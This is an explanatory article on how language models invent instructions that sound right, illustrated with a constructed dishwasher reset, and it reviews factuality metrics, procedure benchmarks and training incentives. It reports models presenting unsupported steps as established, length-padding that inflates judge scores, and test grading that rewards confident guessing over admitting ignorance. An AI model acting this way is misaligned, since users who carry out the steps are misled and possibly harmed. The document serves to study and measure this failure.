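# Invented procedures: when language models make up instructions that sound right

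## What it means for a procedure to be invented

An invented procedure is a set of instructions that a language model presents as effective or established when no source, test or sound derivation supports it. It might be a recipe, a laboratory method, a computer command or a breathing exercise.

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first run the program over a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal settings until its predictions fit that text well. People or other programs then grade its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that were graded highly. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

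Researchers call made-up content that a model presents as true a "hallucination". The word usually refers to false statements about the world. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) gives a fabricated historical date and an invented citation as examples. A model can also make up instructions.

### How often people ask for instructions

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used an automated system to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. By July 2025, around 10% of the world's adults had adopted the chatbot.

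Practical guidance is a broad category that includes tutoring as well as how-to advice. For how-to advice alone, *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study's figure of about 8.5% of conversations, and it finds similar patterns in two public collections of chatbot conversations. The true share of requests for procedures is probably higher, because people also ask for procedures when they want recipes, which Chatterji's team filed under seeking information, or help with programming and fitness, which had their own categories.

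More recent figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance was still one of the leading uses of ChatGPT in August 2026, when the chatbot had more than 1 billion users. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, sorted conversations by their main output, which was guidance in 11% of them and explanations in 17%. Recipes again had their own category. More than 80% of the conversations that produced guidance or recipes were personal rather than for work or coursework.

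*How Do I ...?* (2026) covers two sets of conversations between students and chatbots. In both, the most common type of question was procedural, meaning it asked how to proceed or what plan or tool to use. Procedural questions were more common in assessed work than in practice work, by 9 to 23 percentage points depending on the classification scheme.

People also ask for procedures without using the word "how". *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026), which classifies the requests people make when they have a task to complete, counts "I missed my flight" as a request for step-by-step instructions because the traveller wants to know what to do next. The person asking usually has to carry out the steps. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) calls the user in such exchanges "the agent of execution" and warns that flawed answers therefore carry a higher risk of direct and irreversible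 consequences.

### The parts of a procedure

A procedure is an ordered set of actions that someone offers for reaching a stated goal. Chang and colleagues use nearly the same definition, a "goal-conditioned sequence of actions". They collected about 351,000 procedures from web pages and recorded each as a goal, a list of resources and a series of steps.

A procedure also depends on the circumstances in which it is supposed to work. Chang and colleagues rewrote the goals in their collection to state the required constraints, since several different procedures can serve a loosely worded goal. A procedure also has parameters, which are the quantities and settings a step depends on, such as a time, a temperature or a dose. In one of their examples, a recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker, the nuts originally cook for 15 minutes on high with the lid on, then for two to three hours on low with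 the lid off. In a model's version, the cook stirs the nuts on low heat "until the glaze thickens". The ingredients and most of the actions are right, but without the times and the lid settings a cook could not rely on the result.

The rest of this discussion uses a constructed example. A user's dishwasher has frozen with every light on after a power cut, and the user asks a chatbot how to reset it. The goal is a control panel that responds, the circumstances are this particular machine and the power cut, and the resources are the buttons on the panel. The model replies that the user should hold the Start and Delay buttons together (the step) for five seconds (the parameter), and that the lights will then flash to confirm the reset.

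### When a procedure counts as invented

The model presented a combination of two buttons as the way to reset the machine. Both buttons exist, but the manufacturer never gave that combination a function. No manual or repair guide mentions it, and nobody has tried it and found that it works, so the procedure is invented.

The opposite of an invented procedure is a grounded one, which something real supports. The support could be the manufacturer's manual, a technician's test of the combination on the same machine, or a sound derivation. For example, someone with the circuit diagram might work out that cutting the power for a minute will clear the panel's memory, even if no manual mentions it.

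Everything the model names in the dishwasher answer exists, which makes the invention easy to miss. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), which tests how models respond to programming requests that nobody can satisfy, defines hallucination in code as introducing "an entity, a property, or a claim" that does not exist or cannot hold. The dishwasher answer contains an invented property. A user who finds both buttons on the panel has confirmed that they exist, but not that they reset the dishwasher.

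Whether a procedure is invented doesn't depend on whether the user gets the desired result. Suppose the model adds an earlier step, telling the user to switch the dishwasher off at the wall for a minute. The power cut restarts the panel, but the user then holds the two buttons and thinks that fixed it. The button press is still invented, even though the answer as a whole appeared to work.

Grounded instructions can also fail, because manuals and websites contain mistakes. Chang and colleagues asked a language model whether each web procedure in their test set would reasonably achieve its goal, and it accepted 96.6% of them. The other 3.4% may be wrong even though they have a real source.

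### Four things that are not invention

Suppose the manufacturer did build in a reset, which the manual describes as holding Start and Delay for five seconds, and the model writes "two seconds". The user ends up with the same frozen panel, but this is a slip in a grounded procedure, because the reset exists and anyone with the manual can correct the answer by changing one number.

Leaving out a step is also different from inventing one. The model might give the right buttons and the right time but omit that the door has to be shut first. Chang and colleagues would call this a critical failure, meaning an omission, addition, contradiction or vagueness serious enough to stop a procedure from reaching its goal. In one of their examples, a co-owner wants to sell a share of an apartment. The reference procedure includes a 30-day wait, during which the other owners can say whether they want to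 buy. The model's version omits the wait and goes straight from notifying the owners to preparing and signing the sale. The notary, the letter and the receipt all come from the reference procedure, but a seller who followed the model's steps would skip a legal requirement.

Some invented steps cause critical failures, but others are harmless, such as an unnecessary button press after a reset has already worked. A procedure taken from a reliable source can also have a critical failure if one line is missing.

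Outdated advice differs from an invented procedure because it once had a reliable source. Suppose that the Start and Delay buttons did reset machines built before 2020, and that the manufacturer then moved the function to a different button. The language model's answer comes from the old manual, and technicians used it for years. It is wrong only because the machines changed, and the user could have caught the error by comparing their machine's model number with the one in that manual. If the reset were invented, there would be no old manual to compare against.

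An invented procedure can also become correct later. Dasu and colleagues call hallucinations "relative" if they are false now but could in principle become true. Someone may publish a software package under the exact name a model made up, and a manufacturer could issue an update that gives Start and Delay a function. A finding that a procedure is invented should therefore include the date it was checked.

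A model can also propose an untested procedure honestly. It might say that it knows of no documented reset for this machine, but that some appliances respond to a pair of buttons and the user could try Start and Delay, though this may not work. Nothing supports this suggestion either, but the model has presented it as an experiment, so the user can decide whether to try it. Such proposals can be useful, since an untried laboratory method may turn out to work.

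The warning has to apply to the steps, however. Dasu and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if the model states that a task is impossible and then writes the code anyway. The same rule makes sense for the dishwasher. If the answer begins with a remark that controls vary between machines and then states that the lights will flash to confirm the reset, the user still receives an invented procedure, because the remark doesn't change how the model presents the button press.

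### The perfect debugger test

Dasu and colleagues propose a practical test for telling an ordinary programming error from a hallucination. They ask whether a perfect debugger, someone who can find and correct any mistake in a program, could fix the code without changing what it is grounded in.

Their example of an error is a version of quicksort, a standard sorting method, that divides the list at the wrong boundary. Quicksort is real, so the debugger corrects the boundary and the program works. Their example of a hallucination is code that loads a module called torchtext.secure_tokenizers, which does not exist. Rearranging the surrounding code won't fix this, so the debugger has to replace the module with something else.

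The same test works for the dishwasher if we replace the debugger with a perfect repairer who has all the manufacturer's documents. The repairer corrects the number if the model wrote two seconds instead of five, and adds a line if the model left out the step involving the door. But if the manufacturer never gave those buttons a reset function, changing the timing or order of the steps won't help, and the repairer has to discard the combination.

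The test alone cannot identify invented procedures, because some others also fail it. The outdated reset must be discarded if the user owns a newer machine, so it fails just as an invented one does, but its basis once existed. The honest proposal fails too, and only the way the model presented it keeps it from counting as invented. The test is most useful for slips and missing steps.

It also leaves some borderline cases. A common one in programming is when a model chooses a function that exists in an API (the set of functions a piece of software makes available to programmers) but is wrong for the purpose. Dasu and colleagues treat this as an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading of the request, and as a hallucination if the model claims the function does something it doesn't.

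Suppose that holding Start and Delay for five seconds actually cancels the current wash and pumps out the water. The user asked for a "reset". If the user wanted to stop a wash and begin again, the answer is adequate. If the user wanted to revive a frozen panel, the model has made an error by misreading the request and picking the wrong function. If the model adds that the combination clears stored fault codes, and it does not, that part of the answer is invented. The steps are the same in each case, so classifying the answer also requires looking at the request and the claims around the steps.

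A case is harder to classify if the real reset is Start and Eco, and the model writes Start and Delay. The repairer needs to change only one word, which suggests a slip, but that word is half of the button combination that the whole answer depends on. Neither the text of the answer nor the test is enough to tell whether the model reproduced a real instruction with one button wrong or put together something that sounded like a reset.

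### Another use of "procedural hallucination"

The phrase "procedural hallucination" already has a different technical meaning. Karim and colleagues use it for a model's failure to carry out a clear specification in its prompt (the text the model receives) when the correct answer can be worked out from that text. In their example, a model counts the letter r in "strawberry". It goes through the letters correctly and keeps a running count, but when the written working grows long, it gives a final answer of 6 or 8 instead of 3.

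Most of their experiments use a simpler task. The prompt assigns a value to a name, continues with long filler text and ends with a question about the value. When models gave the wrong value, the researchers often found the right one in the model's internal state. For one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a simple classifier recovered it 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. In one setting where the assignment was far from the question, restating it correctly near the question raised the same model's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400.

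In the dishwasher case, this would happen if a user pasted in the whole manual, including the correct reset, and the model gave the wrong pair of buttons. Repeating the relevant line next to the question might well fix this error, but for an invented reset there is no such line to repeat.

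## How an invented procedure differs from an invented fact

A wrong date for a battle is an error in one statement, and anyone with a reliable history book can find it. The argument for treating an invented procedure as a separate kind of failure has three premises: that an instruction doesn't state anything but does imply a claim about what will happen, that a procedure can fail even when every statement in it is true, and that methods that check an answer one statement at a time therefore miss some invented procedures. All three are partly true, but the distinction they support is narrower than it first appears.

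### What an instruction claims

An instruction such as "Hold Start and Delay for five seconds" is neither true nor false, and some automatic fact-checkers rely on this. *VeriFact* (2025) compares clinical text written by language models with patients' health records. Its prompt includes the statement that imperative statements "do not have a truth value", with "Close the door!" as one example.

People still call instructions wrong, because anyone who offers steps as the way to do something implies a claim about them. Written out, the claim is:

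> If a person follows steps S in circumstances C, goal G results with probability at least p and without harm H.

For the frozen dishwasher, S is the button press, C is that machine after a power cut, and G is a panel that responds. Speakers rarely mention p or H. A flat instruction suggests that p is close to 1, while "this sometimes works" suggests a much lower value. If a method works one time in five, it is fair to say that it sometimes works but misleading to give it as a flat instruction.

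"Results" has to mean that the steps bring about the goal. Someone with a cold who drinks onion tea every day will almost certainly have recovered after two weeks, but would have recovered without the tea. The claim therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened if the person had done nothing.

Instructions can achieve their goal and still cause harm. In *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, the philosopher Peet imagines a tourist, Sally, who gets directions to a composer's house that lead through a forbidden zone. The route works, but bad things happen to other people when someone takes it. Peet concludes that Sally has learned how to find the house, but not how she ought to find it.

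The word "follows" also assumes that the reader is able to carry out the instructions. Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind*, pointed out that a boy who can only recite the rules of chess does not know how to play. Accurate instructions for a difficult figure-skating jump would be useless to almost everyone, so a failed attempt doesn't show that someone made them up. This is one reason Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, asked whether there is a useful notion of knowing how that people gain by testimony, meaning just by accepting what someone says. Peet answers that there is, at least in easy cases. If a local who knows the way tells Sally that the house is the red one on Bond Street, and she can find Bond Street, she now knows how to get there. Resetting a dishwasher is also an easy case, because the user needs no skill, only a reliable source.

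In another version of Peet's story, the local has no idea where the composer lived. He wants to mislead Sally, so he names a pretty red house he once noticed on Bond Street, and it happens to be the right one. His directions work, but Peet argues that Sally still doesn't know how to find the house, because her informant was unreliable. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Peet takes another from Yuri Cath, in which someone fills a household guide with misleading instructions, but a computer error at the printer's replaces one entry with random text that happens to describe correctly how to change a light bulb. Cath thinks a reader of that entry does learn how to change a bulb.

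The definition of an invented procedure doesn't depend on who is right. The local's directions and the misprinted entry both make the conditional claim true. But a person who presents a procedure as established also implies that something supports it, and nothing supports either of these.

### How a procedure fails when its parts are right

*FABLE* (Pallagani, Gupta and colleagues) defines a procedural text as a goal, a set of steps and an order over those steps. Someone who checks each step separately never checks the order. Completeness is also a property of the whole procedure. In the apartment sale that Chang and colleagues describe, each remaining step is a normal part of selling property, but the sale goes wrong because the 30-day wait is missing. Fit to the circumstances is a property of the whole too. A cake made from a recipe that works at sea level may collapse at 3,000 metres,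 even though no single line of the recipe is wrong.

A small chance of error at each step also adds up over a whole procedure. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and each is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. At 0.95 per step, it is about 60%. Chang and colleagues kept web procedures with 5 to 15 steps. At 15 steps, the longest they kept, the two probabilities fall to 74% and 46%.

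The assumption that errors in different steps are independent is a strong one, since a misreading of the goal will probably make several steps wrong at once. At the same error rate per step, clustering leaves more procedures with no errors. If each step is right 98% of the time, between 80% and 98% of ten-step procedures must be free of errors, however the errors are distributed. If each step is right 95% of the time, the range is 50% to 95%. Assuming independence gives results near the bottom of both ranges.

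The average accuracy of steps doesn't show how many procedures are usable. Suppose two models write ten-step procedures. The first makes one mistake in every procedure that causes it to fail, while the second gets nine out of ten procedures completely right and every step of the tenth wrong. Both models get 90% of steps right, but only the second produces any usable procedures.

However, a procedure can still work when some of its steps are wrong. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *To Skip, to Swap or to Not Swap?*, sort the steps in instruction manuals into sequential, interchangeable and optional ones. Skipping an optional step or swapping two interchangeable ones does no harm. If only half of all wrong steps stop a procedure from working, a ten-step procedure in which each step has a 95% chance of being right succeeds about 78% of the time instead of 60%.

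A more serious difficulty for this premise is that the arithmetic applies to any long text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, divided biographies written by ChatGPT into short statements and found about 35 in each. Even if every statement had a 98% chance of being right, only about half of the biographies would be free of errors. Procedures differ from biographies in how much one error can spoil. Someone who reads a biography with one wrong date still has 34 correct statements, whereas someone who follows a ten-step procedure with one ruinous step may get no benefit from the other nine.

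A biography can also fail as a whole, even when its individual facts are largely right. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England, which says that she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it and became queen. The text is incomplete in much the same way as the apartment sale. The difference between biographies and procedures is therefore only one of degree, in that a gap makes a biography worse but often stops a procedure from working at all.

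### Scoring answers one claim at a time

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a long answer by splitting it up. In FActScore, a method from Min and colleagues, a language model breaks the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker then compares each statement with a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that the source supports.

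Every statement counts equally in the score. Min and colleagues list this as an assumption, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps it. The score therefore depends on how finely the model splits the text, and *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) points out that the splitting has no clear end. A sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York splits into one statement for each state, and further splitting eventually yields "California exists". If one of a procedure's ten steps ruins the result, the procedure scores 90%. If each step is split into three statements and only one of the thirty is wrong, the same procedure scores nearly 97%.

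The following constructed answer has two steps in the wrong order:

> To change a flat tyre, park on level ground and put the handbrake on. Lift the car with the jack until the tyre clears the ground. Loosen the wheel nuts by turning them anticlockwise. Take the wheel off, fit the spare and tighten the nuts.

A driver changing a wheel should loosen the nuts slightly before lifting the car. Once the wheel is in the air, it may spin when the driver pushes on the wrench, and the force can knock the car off the jack. Suppose a model's instructions put the lifting first, and a checker splits them into five statements: a handbrake holds a parked car still, a jack can lift a car, wheel nuts loosen anticlockwise, a spare can replace a flat wheel, and the nuts hold the wheel on. Reliable sources support all five, so the instructions score 100%. The correct version also scores 100%, because the order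 of the statements doesn't affect the score.

A more careful extraction might produce the statement "the driver loosens the nuts after lifting the car", and a checker could catch that error. But the method doesn't require statements to include the order of events, and evidence suggests that order is usually lost. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model retell each one with the events rearranged. Every event in the retelling still came from the original, but the story was false. In one example, a man's violence towards a woman appears to be a response to her going out with someone else, although the violence came first.

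They then measured how often each scoring method ranked a true summary above a false one. FActScore did so 50.45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When Zheng and colleagues added a separate check on the order of events, the figure rose to 65.25%, only slightly better than the 64.23% they got by asking the same small model, GPT-4o mini, to judge the whole text at once. Newer models would probably do better at judging a whole text, but they would not fix a method that discards the order of events before adding up the results.

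These were stories, so the blind spot isn't limited to procedures. The swapped tyre steps aren't an invented procedure either, since anyone with a manual can put them back in order. Another feature of these methods matters more for invented procedures.

FActScore's successors often remove instructions before checking a model's output. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that FActScore treats everything in a text as checkable, including opinions and figures of speech, and so marks models down unfairly. Their method extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe an event or a state. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes this rule as excluding "suggestions, advice, or instructions". In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) check whole sentences instead of fragments, but they too filter out imperative sentences as "intrinsically unverifiable".

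Researchers still work this way. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) credits VeriScore with not treating every claim as verifiable. *PROBE* (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models detect hallucinations, and the first of its four steps is to split the text into claims.

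The exclusion makes sense for the purpose Song and colleagues had in mind, but it lets an invented procedure through if the facts around it are true. Here is another constructed answer:

> Metals shrink as they cool, and aluminium shrinks more than steel. If an aluminium wheel has stuck to its steel hub, hold a bag of ice against the wheel for ten minutes and then pull.

Both statements about metals are correct, but they are evidence against using ice, because the wheel fits around the hub and cooling it would tighten its grip. Suppose also that no manual recommends the ice and nobody has tested it. Under VeriScore's rule, an extractor would keep the two statements about metals and drop the rest. Precision, the share of extracted claims that search results support, would then be two out of two.

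VeriScore also measures recall, which is meant to penalise answers that leave things out. It divides the number of supported claims by K, the median number of claims in models' answers to questions of that type, and caps the result at 1. The final score combines precision and recall. If K is 2, the answer about the ice gets full marks. If K is higher, the model could raise its score by adding true remarks about metals. Recall depends only on the number of supported claims, so leaving out a safety step lowers it no more than leaving out a piece of trivia.

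FActScore might do better here, since it is meant to turn everything into statements. If it produced "ice frees a stuck wheel", the checker would find no support. The answer would still score two out of three, so it would look mostly accurate. The premise therefore holds for answers whose instructions never reach the checker, and for answers where correct background outweighs one bad instruction in the average. It doesn't show that splitting a text into claims always fails.

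### Is the implied claim just another fact?

"Holding Start and Delay for five seconds resets this dishwasher" is a statement about the world, and it is false in the same way as a wrong date. A critic could therefore argue that an invented procedure is a made-up fact phrased as an instruction, and that the remedy is to write the fact out and check it.

Many philosophers, known as intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of acting is a way to do it. Ryle rejected that view, but his chess example concerns the skill of the person acting, which is separate from whether the instructions are true.

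The remedy is also practical. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) evaluates an AI agent that answers support questions about an Amazon service for running experiments on users. Under the prompt used to extract claims from the agent's answers, a recommended fix, such as doing one thing and then another, counts as a claim to be checked.

This objection is right that invented procedures involve no special kind of falsehood, but two practical differences remain. The first is that the answer doesn't state the claim to be checked, so somebody has to construct it. To check "Press the two buttons", the checker first has to add the goal from the user's question, the type of machine and some idea of how reliably the method should work. A checker that adds the wrong circumstances will test the wrong claim.

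The other difference is in the evidence needed. One good record can settle the date of a battle. A procedure is supposed to work for everyone who follows the steps in the relevant circumstances, so a single success doesn't establish that it does, and often nobody has written anything about it. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) illustrates how much a written reference can leave open. Masoero evaluated an AI agent that answers support questions about a service for running experiments on users. A language model extracted 1,121 factual assertions from 192 of the agent's answers, and three language models acting as judges compared them with human engineers' replies to the same questions. The engineers' replies settled only 302 of the assertions, of which 245 (81.1%) were correct. Another 813 went unverified because the engineers hadn't mentioned the matter. Masoero thinks most of these are probably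 fine, but the comparison cannot establish that. An invented fix that no engineer discussed would be among the unverified assertions, if the extraction picked it up.

### Is it only bad planning?

Another critic might say that researchers already call steps that don't reach their goal a planning failure. In computer science, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a desired one. Pallagani and colleagues define a planning problem as including a transition function, which specifies what each action does to each state. A planner can fail by putting actions in the wrong order or leaving out one that a later step needs.

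The swapped tyre steps and the missing 30-day wait are both failures of this sort. Language models have trouble with the underlying reasoning. Pallagani and colleagues asked models how ingredients, locations and objects change from step to step in recipes, travel routes and machine-generated plans. The best of the small models they compared, each with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered 82.63% of the questions correctly. The majority answer of a group of people was correct 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes contradicted themselves about whether two steps had to be done in order.

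The dishwasher reset has only one step, so the mistake can't be in the order of the steps. The plan would work if holding the two buttons restarted the panel. The mistake is in the transition function, where the model has given the action an effect it doesn't have. The ice on the wheel is the same kind of mistake. Better planning would not fix it, since even a flawless planner working from invented effects would produce instructions that fail.

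Planning research also has no special concern with whether someone presents a plan as a guess or as the established method.

The objection therefore removes much of the argument about wholes and parts. Wrong order and missing steps are mostly planning errors, and they can spoil a grounded procedure as easily as an invented one. That leaves invented effects and procedures falsely presented as established.

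### Facts that people act on

A fabricated fact can be as dangerous as an invented procedure. Suppose a model writes "The usual dose is two tablets" when the correct dose is half a tablet. This is a single false statement with no steps, but a patient may act on it within a minute. The same is true of a false statement that a mushroom is edible. Both statements also imply a conditional claim. Giving a dose in answer to a patient's question implies that if the patient takes it, it will help and won't cause harm.

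The distinction between invented procedures and invented facts doesn't show which is more dangerous, since many invented procedures are harmless and some invented facts kill. It also doesn't depend on whether a sentence is phrased as a statement or a command. "The usual dose is two tablets" and "Take two tablets" give the patient the same information, but under VeriScore's rule an extractor should keep the first and drop the second. A developer who relied on the resulting score could improve it by having the model phrase its doubtful claims as commands.

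A checker has to establish more for an invented procedure than for an invented fact. A pharmacist can compare a dose with one entry in a reference book, taking account of the patient's age and weight. A ten-step procedure with no source has no such entry, so the checker has to find out whether each action has the effect the answer relies on, whether the steps work in that order and whether anything is missing, and may have to carry out the whole procedure to be sure.

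## Why models write procedures that look right and fail

Nobody could carry out thousands of procedures to see which ones work, so researchers use language models to grade them. Chang and colleagues built How2Bench, a test graded this way, from procedures they had collected from the web. Its results show how often models' instructions fail, and that models learn what instructions look like long before they learn to write ones that work.

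### How often procedures fail

How2Bench contains 500 procedures from each of 14 topics, including food, law, health and industrial work. A model receives the goal, the list of resources and the number of steps, and must write exactly that many steps, each in one short sentence. A language model acting as judge compares the answer with the procedure from the web and lists any critical failures. An answer with even one critical failure fails.

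To find out whether a judge model could do this reliably, Chang and colleagues had three people mark 200 procedures. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 83.0% of them, while each person's agreement with the others ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%. The researchers then trained a much smaller and cheaper model to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, and it agreed with the human majority 80.5% of the time. That is good enough for comparing models over 7,000 procedures, but may not be for checking a single answer.

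In early trials, many annotators either marked every difference from the web procedure as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. The researchers rewrote the training materials and kept the three annotators who did best on a qualification test.

The table gives the results for seven models released in 2025. The last column shows how the odds of success change with each extra step, after allowing for the topic, the number of resources and the length of the answer.

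| Model | Procedures with no critical failure | Odds of success multiply by, per extra step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.846 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3% | 0.813 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% | 0.795 |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.0% | 0.765 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 43.2% | 0.751 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3% | 0.737 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 30.2% | 0.756 |

Even the best of these models failed on about a third of the procedures, and every model did worse on longer ones. These odds imply that if GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of five-step procedures in some topic, it would succeed on about 43% of 15-step ones. Chang and colleagues point out that tasks with more steps may be harder, and that longer answers also leave more room for mistakes.

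Newer models do better. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definition of a critical failure to 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, using a similar judge model. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote procedures without a critical failure 92.1% of the time. This percentage isn't comparable with the earlier one, because the tasks differ and some of the wikiHow tasks have only two steps.

Length still mattered in another of their tests, in which models had to put shuffled steps back in order. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the exact order for 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Some of these errors are harmless, since the test counts an answer as wrong even if the misplaced steps could be done in either order.

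### What the scores leave out

Both tests count all critical failures, not just inventions. When Chang and colleagues read failed answers, they found missing steps, missing or wrong parameters, unsafe actions and steps that contradicted each other. Refusals also count as failures, so GPT-5 failed one item by declining to give instructions for a laboratory method that copies and repairs a ring of DNA.

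The scores can also miss inventions. The judge's instructions are to rely on the web procedure, use as little outside knowledge as possible and accept harmless additions, so a made-up step that does nothing would pass. The test also excludes procedures like the dishwasher reset. Chang and colleagues removed any that depend on a particular product or website, or that require clicking through menus, because these are hard to verify and go out of date.

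Evaluators sometimes record an invented procedure as a different kind of failure. In an example from Rahmani and colleagues, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to explain how to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour. The wikiHow method replaces two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch. The model said to sift the flour repeatedly "until powdery and smooth" and then store it as cake flour. The judge listed this as a missing step because the cornstarch was absent. But the answer is also wrong about what sifting does, just as the dishwasher answer is wrong about what the two buttons do. Neither team counted how many of the failures it found were inventions like these, so their share is unknown.

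### Form first, validity later

The developers of Olmo, a family of open models, publish copies saved at different points in training, and Chang and colleagues ran their test on these copies. They also measured simple features of form, such as whether the answer had the requested number of steps. The table shows results during training for the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion adjustable numbers. An update is one round of adjustment to those numbers.

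| Point in training | Wrong number of steps | No critical failure |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 updates | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| 33,000 updates | 2.4% | 13.3% |
| 66,000 updates | 1.2% | 17.1% |
| 262,000 updates | 2.1% | 22.3% |
| 656,000 updates (end of the first stage) | 0.6% | 32.3% |
| After all later training | 1.7% | 42.5% |

After about 5% of the first training stage, the model almost always wrote the right number of steps, but only 13.3% of its procedures were free of critical failures. That share more than tripled by the end of training, while the form of the procedures hardly changed. Smaller models learned the form more slowly, and the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, still wrote the wrong number of steps 12% of the time at the end of its first stage.

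Models probably learn the format of instructions more reliably than the details because the format appears in far more of their training text. Tutorials on cooking nuts, notarizing a document and fixing a pipe all use numbered steps that begin with a verb, but far fewer pages say how long to cook the nuts. A tidy list of steps is therefore very weak evidence that a procedure works, because even a model that gets most procedures wrong can produce one.

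Chang and colleagues next trained three models further, rewarding procedures that the small judge passed. Each model's score rose by more than 10 points: from 30.3 to 43.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 38.5 to 48.6 for Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode on, and from 27.3 to 37.9 for a reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, the gains were 8.8 to 11.1 points, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, the gains were 6.8 to 9.2. Most of the improvement therefore wasn't specific to the judge used in training.

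This training seems to draw on what a model has already learned. Copies of Olmo 3 7B from different points in its first stage of training all received the same further training, with rewards from the judge. This raised the score by 3.6 points for a copy that was 10% of the way through the first stage, and by 20.3 points for one that had finished it.

The gains above come from runs in which the models also earned a reward for staying close to the length of the web procedure. In trial runs without that reward, Qwen3 8B wrote answers 1.53 times as long as the web procedures and scored 67.0, almost the same as GPT-5. Chang and colleagues don't believe that score, because they had already found that rewriting a procedure in more words, while trying to add no new information, could raise its grade.

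*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues more broadly that rewarding length and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrications. The runs without length control support the part about length. Chang and colleagues measured only the length and score of the text, so we don't know whether the extra text contained more inventions.

### Why a guess pays

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model that lacks a valid procedure writes a plausible one instead of answering that it doesn't have one. A proof or an experiment supports each reason, but in a different setting, so applying it to recipes and reset instructions is an inference.

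Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide the problem into two parts: where errors come from, and why they survive later training. They begin with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Imagine using the model to sort valid answers from invalid ones, according to how probable it finds each answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that

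> error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ invalid answers) − δ

The error rate is how often the model produces an invalid answer, and the sorting error is how often it mistakes a valid answer for an invalid one, or the reverse, when half are valid. The fraction is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of invalid ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and is usually small after this first stage. If a model sorts no better than chance, and nearly all possible answers are invalid, nearly everything it produces will be wrong.

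An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024) deals with facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's. It implies that a model will make up such facts at a rate at least about equal to the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once indicates how many others the model has never seen.

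A button combination is arbitrary, much like a birthday, because the manufacturer could have chosen any pair of buttons. The order of steps for changing a tyre follows from how wheels and jacks work, and thousands of pages repeat it. If the proof also applies to procedures, models should most often invent arbitrary details such as button combinations, menu names and command options. The tests described above were not designed to check this prediction. The general formula also becomes weaker for tasks with many acceptable methods, because it subtracts a larger fraction.

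These results don't make invention unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a stronger argument, by Xu and colleagues, that every language model must hallucinate on some possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could easily avoid hallucinating by responding "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarises the same research, says that language models can also abstain when uncertain.

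The second part of their explanation is that grading discourages models from saying they don't know. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing some made-up content.

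Chang and colleagues' training reward has the same feature. It gives up to one point each for passing the judge, numbering the steps correctly and keeping to the right length. A procedure that doesn't work can therefore still earn two points, while a one-line reply that the model knows of no reliable method would earn almost nothing. This was reasonable for their purpose, since every goal in the training set came with a procedure, but a model trained this way gets no practice in declining.

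Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests should state a penalty for wrong answers. If a model loses nine points for a wrong answer and gains one for a right answer, guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. They repeat the case against accuracy-based grading in a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

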